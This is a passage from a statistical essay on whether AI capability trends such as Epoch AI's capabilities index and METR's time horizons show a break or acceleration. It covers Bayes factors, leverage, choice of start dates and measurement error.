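Bayes factor = (1 + *vD*)^(−1/2) × [1 − *R* × *vD* / (1 + *vD*)]^(−(*n* − 2)/2).

Here *R* is the share of the straight line's RSS that the bend removes, and *v* is the prior variance of the slope change divided by the noise variance. *D* is the sum of squares left after fitting a straight line to the hinge. It measures how much information the models provide about a bend at that date.

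For 8 April 2024, *R* is 0.417 and *D* is 1.94. The noise is about 3.1 points, so a prior standard deviation of 10 points a year gives *v* = 10.1. The better fit contributes a factor of 44 and the spread of the prior a factor of 0.22, for a Bayes factor of 9.7. But nobody chose that date in advance, and averaging over every date in Epoch AI's search range reduces the Bayes factor nearly fourfold, to 2.6.

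| Method or width of prior | Bayes factor | Break probability, prior odds 1:1 | Break probability, prior odds 1:5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIC | 5.7 | 85% | 53% |
| BIC3 | 1.4 | 58% | 22% |
| 5 points a year | 2.8 | 74% | 36% |
| 10 points a year | 2.6 | 72% | 34% |
| 20 points a year | 1.6 | 61% | 24% |
| 40 points a year | 0.8 | 46% | 14% |

A vaguer prior lowers the Bayes factor because it puts most of its probability on slope changes far larger than the 7 points a year in the data. Once the prior is wide, doubling its width roughly halves the Bayes factor. At a width of 40 points a year, the same 17 scores slightly favour a straight line. Using a very wide prior here amounts to expecting any change to be enormous, which is not a cautious assumption. Li and colleagues found that their results hardly depended on the corresponding setting, but they analysed 114 years of monthly temperatures.

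A prior width of 5 or 10 points a year is easier to defend for a series that first rose by about 8 points a year. These priors treat slowdowns and speed-ups as equally likely. Someone who had ruled out a slowdown before seeing the scores could raise the Bayes factor at a width of 10 from 2.6 to about 4.9. Even then, with prior odds of 1 to 5 for a break, its probability would be about 50%.

### Measurement error and correlated errors

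All these calculations treat the 17 scores as equally reliable, although the published interval for GPT-4 is about 4.6 times as wide as the one for o1. A Bayesian model can include these differences by giving each pair of models *i* and *j* a covariance, which describes how their errors vary together:

*V_ij* = ω² × *e*^(−|*t_i* − *t_j*| / ℓ), plus *s_i*² when *i* = *j*.

The standard deviation *s_i* is the measurement error of model *i*, taken from its published interval. The real scatter of models around the trend is ω, and ℓ is the time over which this scatter stays similar. Both ω and ℓ can have priors. In the likelihood, the analyst replaces RSS / σ² with **r**ᵀ*V*⁻¹**r**, where **r** is the list of residuals. This gives less weight to uncertain scores and treats models with shared errors as partly redundant. The likelihood also needs a factor of |*V*|^(−1/2), which keeps the fit from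 attributing every deviation from the trend to large errors.

The first calculation accounts for measurement error alone, treating Epoch AI's intervals as independent 90% ranges and assuming one point of real scatter. GPT-5 has no interval because Epoch AI fixes its score at 150, so the calculation gives it the same error as o3. With a prior width of 10 points a year, the Bayes factor for a break at an unknown date falls only from 2.6 to 2.3. The estimated date changes much more, because the early scores are too uncertain to show clearly when the slope changed. April is now favored over the day of ChatGPT's release by about 3 to 1, down from 16 to 1. If there was a break, the probability that it came in 2022 doubles to about 15%.

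Correlated errors have more effect on estimates of whether a trend changed. Li and colleagues note that correlation can make breaks much harder to detect, because analysts often mistake real shifts in level for correlation. Analysts could miss a change in slope in the same way. Li and colleagues model each error in their evenly spaced monthly data as partly a continuation of the previous ones. The exponential term in the formula does the same for unevenly spaced dates. If ℓ is three months, the errors for o3 and o3-pro, released eight weeks apart, have a correlation of 0.55, while those for GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, released almost a year apart, are nearly independent.

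Because neighbouring residuals have a correlation of 0.23, the 17 models contain roughly as much information as 11 independent ones. Replacing 17 with 11 in the BIC calculation gives (236.8 / 138.2)^5.5 / 11 = 1.8, less than a third of the published Bayes factor. This adjustment is rough, and putting a prior on ℓ would make the final probability account for uncertainty about the correlation.

### A prior centred on ChatGPT's release

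An analyst who suspects a break in 2022 could give dates around 30 November, when ChatGPT was released, more prior probability than others, though one objection is that this assumes the answer. Li and colleagues use a similar prior for weather stations, making dates with a documented station move or instrument change about five times as likely as other dates to be breaks. Climatologists have evidence that such changes often shift the readings, but nobody has a comparable record of how product launches affect AI trends.

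The same fivefold prior preference for the day of ChatGPT's release would cut April's lead from 16:1 to about 3:1. With measurement error included, it would turn a 3:1 lead for April into a 1.6:1 lead for ChatGPT's release, so the posterior would favor November 2022 only because of the prior.

The argument for naming a break's date in advance applies to the question of whether there was a break at all. Someone who names one date doesn't have to average over nearly four years of worse-fitting dates, and so avoids the penalty for searching. Naming a date also makes the hypothesis easier to refute, because a break at some other date no longer counts in its favour.

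In this series, however, specifying ChatGPT's release as the break date helps little. With a prior width of 10 points a year, the Bayes factor for a break on 30 November 2022 against no break is 0.6, which is slight evidence against a break on that date. Including measurement error raises it to 1.9, which is slight evidence for one.

Any effect would appear with a delay, so a prior spread evenly over the following year is more realistic. Without measurement error, this prior gives a Bayes factor of 1.4, which would raise a probability of 50% to 58%.

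## Telling a slope change from a jump, a smooth curve or two kinds of model

The calculations so far compare a bent line with a straight one. If the comparison favors the bent line, progress probably did not follow a straight line, but its rate may not have changed at any particular date. A gradual speed-up gives the same result, and so can a one-off jump or a new kind of model with its own trend.

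### A bend fitted to a smooth curve

Suppose one leading model comes out each year and its score follows the quadratic

*y* = 100 + 4*t* + *t*².

The yearly gain is 5 points at first, then 7, then 9, and so on. There is no date at which anything changes abruptly.

| Year | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 100 | 105 | 112 | 121 | 132 | 145 | 160 | 177 |
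| Best bent line | 99 | 106 | 113 | 120 | 131 | 146 | 161 | 176 |

The best straight line rises 11 points a year and has an RSS of 168, while the best bent line has an RSS of 8. The bent line's slope goes from 7 to 15 points a year halfway between years 3 and 4, so an analyst would report that the speed of progress doubled then, although nothing special happened. The bent line's BIC is better by 20 points, almost six times its advantage in the 17 capability records.

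If many evenly spaced models lie exactly on a quadratic curve, the best-fitting bend is in the middle of the period and removes 15/16 of the straight line's RSS. Starting the series later would therefore move the fitted bend later, whereas a real break would stay where it was.

Later models provide another check, because they stay on the new line after a real slope change but rise further and further above it if the trend is a smooth curve. For example, a bent line fitted to years 0 to 5 of the invented series is 3.3 points too low in year 6 and 8.3 points too low in year 7.

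### Five shapes fitted to the 17 records

The next table shows five shapes fitted to the 17 record-setting models on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The jump shape has the same slope throughout, but its level can shift between GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, where the scan with separate lines found its strongest break. The last column extends each shape to 9 June 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.

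| Shape | Parameters | RSS | AIC | BIC | Forecast for June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 2 | 236.8 | 48.8 | 50.4 | 156.9 |
| Quadratic | 3 | 179.6 | 46.1 | 48.6 | 163.4 |
| Slope change in April 2024 | 4 | 138.2 | 43.6 | 47.0 | 162.9 |
| Separate lines for non-reasoning and reasoning models | 4 | 133.0 | 43.0 | 46.3 | 161.1 |
| Jump with one slope | 4 | 88.6 | 36.1 | 39.4 | 163.0 |

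In the quadratic, the pace rises gradually from 6 points a year in December 2021 to 16 in November 2025. The slope change does better by 1.6 on BIC, but the two are practically tied on AICc, the version of AIC for small samples. The quadratic does better on BIC3, which adds a heavier penalty for a break whose date was found by searching. These 17 models aren't enough to tell whether progress sped up suddenly or gradually.

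A downward jump fits the scores best by a wide margin. Scores rise 15.7 points a year before and after the jump, but the later line is 16 points lower, or about one year of growth. The likely explanation is that progress was as fast in 2022 as in 2025 but paused for about a year after GPT-4, rather than that models got worse in 2023. However, the estimate of fast early growth is based on five models with very uncertain scores, four of which came out within 14 weeks.

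Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5, with a 90% interval from 159.3 to 165.8. This is well above the straight line's forecast, while the other four forecasts all lie inside the interval. Epoch AI had re-estimated the scores by then, but those of the reasoning models in both series changed by at most 1.3 points. The half year of new data is therefore strong evidence against constant progress since 2021, but it does not distinguish among the four remaining explanations.

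### Epoch AI's comparison of eight curves

In April 2026, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* used forecasting tests of this kind to compare eight curves on four measures. The first two were the ECI, extended back to GPT-3.5 in March 2022, and the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon. The third combined several mathematics tests, including FrontierMath and problems in the style of the AIME competition. The fourth came from WeirdML V2, a test in which models write machine-learning code.

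| Curve | Formula | Pace of progress |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | *a* + *bt* | constant |
| Reasoning split | one line for each kind of model | can jump and change with reasoning models |
| Piecewise linear | straight, or with one break if BIC prefers it | changes at most once |
| Log-augmented | *a* + *t*(*b* + *c* ln *t*) | rises, but ever more slowly |
| Quadratic | *a* + *bt* + *ct*² | rises by the same amount each year |
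| Power law | *a* + *b*(*t* + *t*₀)^*p*, with *p* > 1 | rises at a rate set by *p* |
| Exponential | *a* + *be*^(*ct*) | rises by the same percentage each year |
| Hyperbolic | *a* + *b*/(*t*₀ − *t*) | becomes infinite at *t*₀ |

Epoch AI judged the curves by expanding-window cross-validation:

1. Fit each curve to the data up to a cutoff date.
2. Measure how far its predictions are from the later data.
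3. Move the cutoff forward by one observation and repeat.

The earliest cutoffs ranged from January 2024 for time horizons to January 2025 for WeirdML, so that each curve had at least four or five points to fit. The main score was the root mean square error over the six months after each cutoff, a period Epoch AI chose in advance. Scoring predictions is fairer than scoring how closely each curve fits the earlier data, because a flexible curve that has fitted the noise will usually predict badly.

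With so few models, one release can determine which curve ranks first, so Epoch AI dropped each observation (or block of daily values) in turn and recalculated the rankings. Any curve that beat the overall top-ranked curve in at least 5% of these trials was included in the "best-performing" set. In a series of 20 models or fewer, a curve needs to do so only once. Epoch AI describes the method as approximate and does not treat it as a formal test.

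Separating reasoning models from non-reasoning models gave the best predictions on three of the four measures. Reasoning models started at a higher level and improved two to three times as fast as non-reasoning models. Several accelerating curves also predicted well on each measure, so Epoch AI could not determine a growth rate.

On WeirdML V2, the single straight line performed best. The benchmark gives AI models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that recent training has not focused on such conditions. But the series has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, which is too little to estimate the earlier slope well, so a real acceleration could have gone undetected.

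Some features of the comparison favour finding an acceleration. Epoch AI did not allow the smooth curves to slow down, so a gradual plateau was not among the candidates. It also chose the reasoning split with hindsight; nobody comparing curves in June 2024 would have known to give reasoning models their own line. The three measures that sped up mostly cover programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers and developers can easily train models by reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers. Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up as much on work that is harder to check.

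### How two kinds of model produce one break

In September 2026, Epoch AI refitted the two lines with newer data. Scores rose 14 points a year across the 13 record-setters among reasoning models and 6 points a year across the 10 record-setters among non-reasoning models.

A record series that pools both kinds of model follows the higher of their two trend lines at each date. If those lines are straight and cross, the slope of the series increases at the crossing even though neither kind of model sped up. This is acceleration in the sense that the best available model started to improve faster, but a forecaster would want to know how long the new kind can keep its pace.

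The pooled series can also give a misleading date. When the first reasoning models came out on 12 September 2024, their trend line was already 4.7 points above the non-reasoning line, a gap equal to almost nine months of non-reasoning progress. A hinged line can't jump, so to follow both slopes it has to turn where the two lines would cross if the reasoning line were extended backwards, in early February 2024. The April 2024 break in the 17 records is therefore compatible with a change that began in September, even though the break falls five months before the first reasoning models came out.

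If the two-line explanation is right, non-reasoning models should have continued at their old pace in 2024, but it isn't clear that they did. The record among them rose 11 points in almost exactly a year, from 126.5 for Claude 3 Opus to 137.6 for GPT-4.5. Their published slope is only 6.4 points a year because it includes GPT-4, whose record stood for most of the previous year. The slope for the other nine models is 10.8 points a year, much closer to the pace of reasoning models. This suggests that something had already changed, or that GPT-4's score is too high.

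Epoch AI classifies every model up to GPT-4.5, released on 27 February 2025, as non-reasoning, except seven that it lists by name. It classifies every later model as reasoning, so the non-reasoning line has to end with GPT-4.5. But Moonshot's Kimi K2, released without a reasoning mode in July 2025, scored 140.6, which would have been a record for non-reasoning models. Including it raises the slope of the non-reasoning line from 6.4 to 7.0.

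The label "reasoning" may not identify the cause either. In its April report, Epoch AI notes that developers also began using more reinforcement learning and more computation per answer within the same few months. A model such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet could have benefited from the added reinforcement learning without producing long chains of reasoning.

### Successive S-curves

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, offer a rival explanation in which the fast period is temporary. In their account, each technology follows an S-curve: it improves quickly when it is new and then levels off. Overall progress can still look exponential as long as another takes over in time.

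They first fitted a single S-curve to the time horizons of 15 leading models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. Its inflection point, where growth in minutes per year is fastest, was 6 June 2025. They then separated base models from reasoning:

horizon = γ₁ × base × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning).

Both "base" and "reasoning" follow S-curves over time, and "reasoning" is zero for models that don't reason. The inflection points are 21 November 2024 for base models and 6 June 2026 for reasoning. This version matches METR's long-run exponential trend until about July 2026 and then levels off.

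They compared the curves by their average squared error on the same data used for fitting.

| Curve | Average squared error |
|---|---|
| Single S-curve | 27 |
| Base and reasoning, both S-curves | 204 |
| METR's exponential | 340 |
| Base and reasoning, both flexible splines | 512 |
| Base and reasoning, both exponential | 2,875 |

This ranking is weak evidence. It uses squared errors in the horizon itself, so a 10% miss on a 100-minute horizon counts 10,000 times as much as a 10% miss on a one-minute horizon. The single S-curve is fitted to minimise this same error, while METR fits the logarithm of the horizon and the two-part models are fitted by maximum likelihood to success on individual tasks. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is unfair and that their two-part models have more parameters. They say they aim to show that a plateau is plausible, and they accept that continued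 exponential growth is plausible too.

Their mathematical argument also fits the recent data poorly. They prove that a product of equally steep, evenly spaced S-curves grows exponentially until the first inflection point, after which its growth rate falls each time another curve levels off. On a log scale, this product bends downward, whereas the measured time horizons bent upward in 2024. A steeper S-curve for reasoning than for base models could produce an upward bend, but the theorem does not cover that case.

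Measurements of later models contradict the single S-curve. An S-curve of this type reaches half its ceiling at its inflection point. GPT-5, released two months after that point, had a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes, so the ceiling should be no higher than about 4.6 hours. Claude Opus 4.5, which METR added to its series seven weeks before the paper appeared, had a horizon of about five hours, according to Cotra. For Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, even the lower end of the 95% interval is 5.3 hours.

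The two-part version allows more growth. If horizons had doubled every seven months from Claude Opus 4.5's five hours, they would have reached about ten hours in July 2026. Reasoning was then about halfway to its ceiling, so horizons could double roughly once more, to 20 hours. METR has measured longer horizons than this. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that in the November update by Kinniment and colleagues, recent models could complete tasks of about a working week, or 40 hours. Horizons were doubling every 3.6 months, and the exponential trend had not broken.

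Epoch AI's index is less informative about the forecast because its September data end on 13 August. No model had beaten Claude Fable 5's June record by then. The reasoning trend had reached 164.5, two points above the record, but the record was still within the trend's 90% prediction interval, which went down to 161.2. Two months without a new record was therefore not unusual.

The general idea of successive S-curves is harder to refute than this forecast. Ge and colleagues expect a plateau unless another breakthrough comes, so anyone can explain continued growth by adding a third curve. METR rejects S-curves because, before a slowdown is visible, small differences in the data lead to very different estimates of the ceiling. The data therefore also can't rule out a ceiling far above the current models.

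### Where METR's series bends

Analysts who agree that time horizons began growing faster disagree about when. *METR Time Horizons*, an essay from early 2026, puts the change at the start of 2024, when growth rose from about threefold to about tenfold a year. Epoch AI's earlier fit put the break in October 2024 and the increase in slope at only 40%.

A bent line fits METR's record-holders better than a straight one by BIC, and its best break is in early 2024. Refitting the bent line thousands of times, each time without a random fifth of the models, puts half of the break dates between late February and early May 2024 and one in twenty before 2023. A break in spring 2024 would come before reasoning models, and several models without reasoning already lie on the steeper line. But separate lines for models with and without reasoning also fit the data well. As with the capabilities index, the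 break date is hard to interpret because a jump with the first reasoning models would make the fitted break earlier.

The growth rate may not have settled after 2024 either. *METR Time Horizons* gives a doubling time of four months for models from 2024 and 2025 together, but three months for those from 2025 alone. A smooth curve would fit this better than a single slope change, although with so few models the difference could easily be due to chance.

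Whether a trend looks like a jump or a slope change can also depend on the required success rate. A reader of the essay pointed out that the 80% horizon, the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time, barely rose after GPT-4, then grew quickly, and returned to its original slope after o3. On that reading, reasoning produced a jump spread over several months instead of a lasting slope change. Claude Opus 4.6's results seemed to confirm this, as its 80% horizon lay on the line through o3 and GPT-5.2 even though its 50% horizon was far above expectations.

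The earliest part of the line also comes from a different set of tasks than the rest. METR left its oldest models out of the 2026 re-estimate because they would have needed major changes to the software that lets models use tools.

### Whether the bend belongs to the scale

All these comparisons assume that equal distances on the scale represent equal amounts of progress. Subtracting 96 from each score in the invented quadratic series and taking the square root turns the eight scores into 2, 3, 4 and so on up to 9. This keeps the models in the same order but removes the acceleration, so whether the series accelerates depends on the scale used.

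For the ECI, the assumed S-curve determines these distances. On this curve, a rise from 50% to 73% on a benchmark counts as the same improvement as a rise from 88% to 95%. A curve of another shape might fit the scores equally well but space the models differently. The benchmarks also changed during the suspected break. Many new benchmarks for mathematics, programming and multi-step reasoning have come out since 2024, and they separate models about 1.5 times as sharply as the older ones. Since reasoning models are particularly good at these tasks, the new benchmarks may have stretched the upper part of the scale.

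The index already estimates how sharply each benchmark separates models, but this prevents sharper tests alone from creating a bend only if every benchmark follows an S-curve of the same shape. Even if a different curve would mostly change small distances and leave large differences between models similar, it could still affect a slope change, which depends on exactly how the models in between are spaced.

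Comparing reasoning with non-reasoning models does not settle the question, because their records hardly overlap on the scale. Non-reasoning records run from 126 to 138 and reasoning records from 137 to 162. If the scale were stretched above about 137, reasoning models would seem to improve faster even if both kinds had progressed equally. Non-reasoning models that score in the 140s and 150s would make a better comparison, but Epoch AI's classification does not allow for such models after February 2025.

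Agreement with METR's series is weaker evidence than it might be, because METR also combined sets of shorter and longer tasks. If success on the longer tasks separates models more sharply, steady progress would appear to speed up as models reached those tasks.

Fithian found that 30-minute tasks are hardly more difficult for AI models than 2-minute ones. This could explain fast growth in horizons below half an hour, but growth should have slowed after that. Instead, horizons rose from just over two hours for GPT-5 to about a working week in little more than a year. Uncertainty about how long people need for the tasks is also an unlikely explanation, because ErnestScribbler found that it hardly affects the doubling time. However, he could not test whether METR had used more skilled people for the harder tasks, which could change the trend.

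A break can appear in one measure but not in others. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes a case from December 2026. OpenAI's data on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, departed from their earlier trend, but the ECI and METR's own capability index did not. METR's tentative explanation is that models differ in how much they benefit from producing longer outputs. A model that predicts text much better but gains less from reasoning at length could then break the perplexity trend while staying on trend in both capability indices.

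## Start dates, single models and measurement error

A slope change can depend on where a series starts and on a few of the models in it. Starting the capabilities series in March 2022 instead of December 2021 removes only three of the 17 models, but raises the estimated speed-up from 1.9-fold to 3.6-fold.

### Leverage and influence

In a straight-line fit, raising the score of a model from the middle of the period lifts the whole line slightly, while raising the last score tilts it. Early and late models therefore affect the slope most. If raising one score by 10 points lifts the fitted line at that model's date by 2 points, the model has a leverage of 0.2. For a straight line,

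leverage = 1/*n* + (*t* − average *t*)² / (sum of all such squared distances).

A line with a bend is also sensitive to individual models near the bend. With the bend fixed at 8 April 2024, leverage is 0.26 for the first model, Gopher, 0.21 for GPT-4 Turbo, which came out a day after the bend, and 0.27 for the last model, Gemini 3 Pro. Between these points it falls to 0.11 for GPT-4 and 0.08 for o1. Leverages always add up to the number of fitted parameters, here three, so the average among 17 models is 0.18. With 170 models, the average would be a tenth of that.

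High leverage does no harm if a model lies where the others would put the line anyway. Cook's distance therefore combines leverage with the residual:

Cook's distance = [*e*² / (*k* × *s*²)] × *h* / (1 − *h*)².

Here *e* is the model's residual, *h* its leverage, *k* the number of fitted parameters and *s*² the estimated noise variance. The result measures how far the whole fitted line would move without that model. Refitting the line with each model left out in turn shows the same effect in more familiar units.

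| Model left out | Leverage | Cook's distance | Slope before | Slope after | Slope ratio | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 8.3 | 15.5 | 1.9 | 10.0 |
| Gopher | 0.26 | 0.57 | 7.3 | 15.6 | 2.1 | 18.1 |
| GLaM | 0.26 | 0.02 | 8.2 | 15.5 | 1.9 | 9.4 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.20 | 0.45 | 9.1 | 15.5 | 1.7 | 11.6 |
| GPT-4 | 0.11 | 0.13 | 8.3 | 16.0 | 1.9 | 13.6 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.21 | 0.06 | 8.6 | 15.0 | 1.7 | 6.4 |
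| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.27 | 0.00 | 8.3 | 15.5 | 1.9 | 8.2 |

Analysts often examine models whose Cook's distance exceeds 4/*n*, which is 0.24 here. Gopher and GPT-3.5 both exceed it. Gopher lies below the line and steepens the earlier slope, while GPT-3.5 lies above the line and flattens the slope. GPT-4 is more than 5 points above the line but has almost no effect on the earlier slope, because it was released near the middle of that period.

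Deleting any single model, including the eleven not in the table, leaves the slope ratio between 1.7 and 2.1. The significance of the break is more fragile. Deleting GPT-4 Turbo lowers F to 6.4, and deleting either Claude 3 Opus or GPT-4o lowers it to 6.8. These values are well below the roughly 9.4 needed for significance after a search, though searching again after each deletion might raise them a little.

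### What these checks miss in a short series

GLaM and Megatron-Turing NLG came out within two months of Gopher and have similarly low scores. If the analyst deletes only one of the three, the other two keep the fitted line almost where it was, so GLaM and Megatron-Turing NLG each have a Cook's distance of 0.02. Single deletions therefore miss the large effect of deleting all three, a problem statisticians call masking.

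With 17 models there are only 136 pairs and 680 triples, so a computer can easily try deleting each one. However, the most damaging of 680 deletions will make the break look doubtful even if it is real. To judge that result, the analyst would have to apply the same 680 deletions to simulated series that contain a break.

Robust regression keeps every model but gives less weight to those far from the line. Huber's version, with its usual settings, gives slopes of 8.4 and 15.7 for the 17 records, almost the same as least squares. It reduces the weight of GPT-3.5 to 0.46, GPT-4 to 0.56 and Gopher to 0.60. GPT-3.5 is the worst outlier because three earlier models cluster at a much lower level. An analyst who removes those three models is instead treating them as the outliers and relying completely on GPT-3.5.

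Huber's method also gives little protection against a model with very high leverage, which can pull the line so close to itself that its residual is small. Least trimmed squares can handle such models because it fits only the majority that lie closest to a single line, typically ten of 17. But only six of the 17 came out before the break, so the method could discard the whole earlier trend as outliers.

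### Starting the series three months later

The next table compares three starting points, again with the break held at 8 April 2024.

| First model in the series | Models before the break | Slope before | Slope after | Slope ratio | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher, December 2021 | 6 | 8.3 | 15.5 | 1.9 | 10 |
| GPT-3.5, March 2022 | 3 | 4.5 | 16.0 | 3.6 | 61 |
| GPT-4, March 2023 | 2 | 2.7 | 16.2 | 6.1 | 36 |

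The first four models climb from 104 to almost 119 in 14 weeks, too fast for any line with a believable slope to fit them. Starting the series with GPT-3.5 removes most of this scatter. The RSS of the bent line then falls from 138 to 33, compared with 216 for the straight line. F rises to 61, which would remain highly significant after any reasonable correction for the search.

The size of the speed-up is now harder to estimate, even though an F of 61 makes the break look certain. Only GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus came out before the break, and the earlier slope depends mostly on them. GPT-3.5's leverage rises to 0.80, so the fitted line passes close to its score, whatever that score is. Its score is less than a point from the line, but its Cook's distance is 1.7. The 90% interval for its score runs from 104.3 to 122.2, and moving the score from the bottom of that interval to the top,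 with everything else unchanged, would raise the slope ratio from 1.5 to 5.4.

Epoch AI stated that its conclusions do not change substantially without the data from before 2023. Progress does speed up with all three starting points, but the size of the speedup changes substantially, from "almost twice as fast" to about six times as fast. The ratio of the slopes exaggerates such differences when the first slope is close to zero. The change in slope is less sensitive, rising from 7.1 to 13.6 points a year. The later slope, which is all that is needed to extend the latest line, barely changes.

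Each start date can be defended. Epoch AI's public index already left out models from before 2023 because they have few benchmark scores, so that cutoff wasn't chosen to make the speed-up look larger. But the series then begins with a record that stood for almost a year, and starting that high flattens the first slope. To include earlier models, Epoch AI accepted some with only three benchmark results, though every model at the frontier had at least four. It has since started from GPT-3.5 in its April 2026 report and from GPT-4 in its September analysis. If an analyst reports only one of the three start dates, readers can't see how much the ratio depends on that choice.

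The time-horizon series has a similar problem at its start. In the data that Epoch AI used, GPT-2's horizon is 0.04 minutes, or about two seconds, and the lower end of its interval rounds to zero. Zero is infinitely far down on a log scale, so the earliest model, which has high leverage, also has an almost unlimited downward error. Changing the tasks can also change the start date. *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* reports a reanalysis that used only tasks that had never been public. It excludes GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 because they had no recorded success on any of those tasks, which left their horizons undefined.

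### Two Go-playing systems in the compute trend

The best-documented case of excluding models from a trend fit is that of AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, two Go-playing systems from 2017. Both used far more training compute than other models of their time. Epoch AI fitted the trend in its running top ten with and without them.

| | With both systems | Without them |
|---|---|---|
| Growth per year, single line | 5.3× | 5.3× |
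| Growth after a slope change | 3.3× | 4.2× |
| Growth after a jump | 4.4× | 4.8× |
| BIC improvement from a slope change | 38 | 21 |
| BIC improvement from a jump | 44 | 19 |

Leaving out the two 2017 systems barely changes the single line, because 2017 is near the middle of a series that runs from 2010 to 2024. It affects the estimated change in slope much more, because both systems came out just before the best break date, January 2018. Including them pulls up the end of the first segment, which makes growth look faster before 2018 and slower afterwards. At the estimated post-2018 rate, compute would grow about 120-fold in four years with them included and 300-fold without them.

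The Go systems also affect which kind of break fits best. Judged by BIC, a jump fits better with them in the data, and a slope change fits better without them, by less than 2 points. The main text of Epoch AI's article describes the slope change, with its 3.3-fold growth, as the best fit for the full data, but a footnote and the appendix give the jump as the better fit. Using the better-fitting break in each case, growth after 2018 is 4.4-fold with the Go systems and 4.2-fold without them, so much of the apparent sensitivity to these two unusually large models comes from forcing a connected line through them.

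### When to leave a model out

Epoch AI gave two reasons for excluding both systems. The first was that they are not typical of modern machine learning, because their developers trained them by intensive reinforcement learning and used most of the compute to simulate games to produce data. The second was that these two systems alone distort the trend. The first reason is good because an analyst could state it without looking at the chart. The second describes the effect of including the systems, and could be used to exclude almost any inconvenient model.

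Excluding a model is legitimate only if the rule for doing so applies to every model. A rule against game-playing systems should also remove OpenAI Five, which plays the video game Dota 2, wherever it would otherwise qualify. A rule based on how developers spent the compute could eventually affect the most important models in the series. According to Epoch AI's notes on xAI's Grok 4, reinforcement learning may have used as much compute as the initial training. An analyst who removed AlphaGo Zero because its compute went to reinforcement learning would have to decide what to do with such models.

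Which models to include also depends on the question. AlphaGo Zero belongs in a study of the most compute used in any training run, but a forecast for language models can reasonably exclude it. Gopher, GLaM and Megatron-Turing NLG are language models like those that came later, so the only argument for excluding them from an analysis of the capabilities index is that their scores are uncertain. That is a reason to give them less weight, not to delete them, because deleting them treats their scores as uninformative and GPT-3.5's as fully reliable.

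Choosing data to fit a conclusion is easiest to recognise when all the exclusions favour the same conclusion. For example, an analyst might remove a low early model as "unrepresentative" and a disappointing late one as "a minor release". Each decision may sound sensible, but the first changes the earlier slope and the second raises the later one. Publishing the fit with and without every excluded model lets readers check the effect of these choices.

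### Errors in compute estimates and scores

Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, with a 90% interval from 8.2 × 10²⁴ to 4.4 × 10²⁵. The interval is much narrower than the estimate's "speculative" label would allow, but its top is still 5.4 times its bottom, or about a year of growth at the frontier. For GPT-5, the interval runs from 2 × 10²⁵ to 2 × 10²⁶, or about 17 months of growth.

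Independent errors of this kind mostly hide breaks by adding noise, but shared errors are more dangerous because they can create false ones. If developers stop publishing details in 2023 and analysts switch to a method that gives half the true compute, the series will show a downward jump of 0.3 orders of magnitude that year even if real growth was steady.

In the capabilities index, the intervals for the first three models are 27 to 33 points wide, while most of those for 2025 models are 4 to 7. The early intervals are also lopsided. Gopher's extends 22 points below its score but less than 6 above it, so if the score is badly wrong, it is probably too high. The true earlier slope would then be steeper than estimated, and the speed-up smaller.

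The early scores probably share some of their errors too. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains that every interval gives a model's position relative to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, the two models that fix the scale. A slight error in how far the scale stretches below 130 would shift the scores of all the oldest models in the same direction. If the four models from before 2023 were each scored 5 points too high, the true earlier slope would be 10.6 points a year, and the slope ratio would fall from 1.9 to 1.4. Independent errors of the same size would partly cancel out.

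Shared errors can be less harmful in time horizons. A reply to *You're gonna need a bigger boat benchmark METR* argues that METR's wide intervals come largely from uncertainty about the set of tasks. Since all models attempt the same tasks, differences between models are more reliable than their individual horizons. But published intervals can also be too narrow. *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* warns that its own may be, because it treats the times people need for the tasks as exactly known.

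### Revised scores

A model's score and its interval can also change long after release. Between December 2025 and September 2026, GPT-4's score in the capabilities index moved by only 0.4 points, but its interval narrowed from 18 points to 9. A break test that accounts for measurement error could therefore give a different result on the September 2026 data, even though the scores look almost the same.

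Revisions matter most when they affect old and new models differently. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes a correction to METR's curve fitting that lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% and earlier models' by less. A fall of 20% is about a third of a doubling. In a two-year series with horizons doubling every four months, lowering only the end by that much would raise the estimated doubling time to 4.2 months. This increase is small compared with the speed-ups analysts have reported, but such an error biases the slope in one direction, so adding more models would not average it out.

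Epoch AI has since made a larger revision to the capabilities index, replacing the least-squares fit with a Bayesian one that assumes benchmark scores follow a beta distribution. This distribution can't produce exactly 0% or 100%, so Epoch AI moves those scores to 0.1% and 99.9%. On the index's S-curve, a score of 99.9% puts a model about one and a half times as far above the benchmark's difficulty as 99% does, so the choice of limit can affect the index, and Tim H (2026) reports in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* that it does. Perfect scores are most common among strong models on old benchmarks, so a different limit could change the spacing between older and newer models.

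The new version also requires at least four benchmark scores between 10% and 90%. Some models with four results under the old rule may no longer qualify, and dropping them could change which models count as records.

### Errors in dates

One of the 17 records probably has the wrong date. The December 2025 file lists Gemini 1.5 Pro with 132.3 points and a release date of 24 May 2024. Epoch AI's September 2026 file separates two versions of the model, one from May 2024 with 127.2 points and one from 24 September 2024 with 132.7. The December 2025 entry seems to combine the May version's date with the September version's ability.

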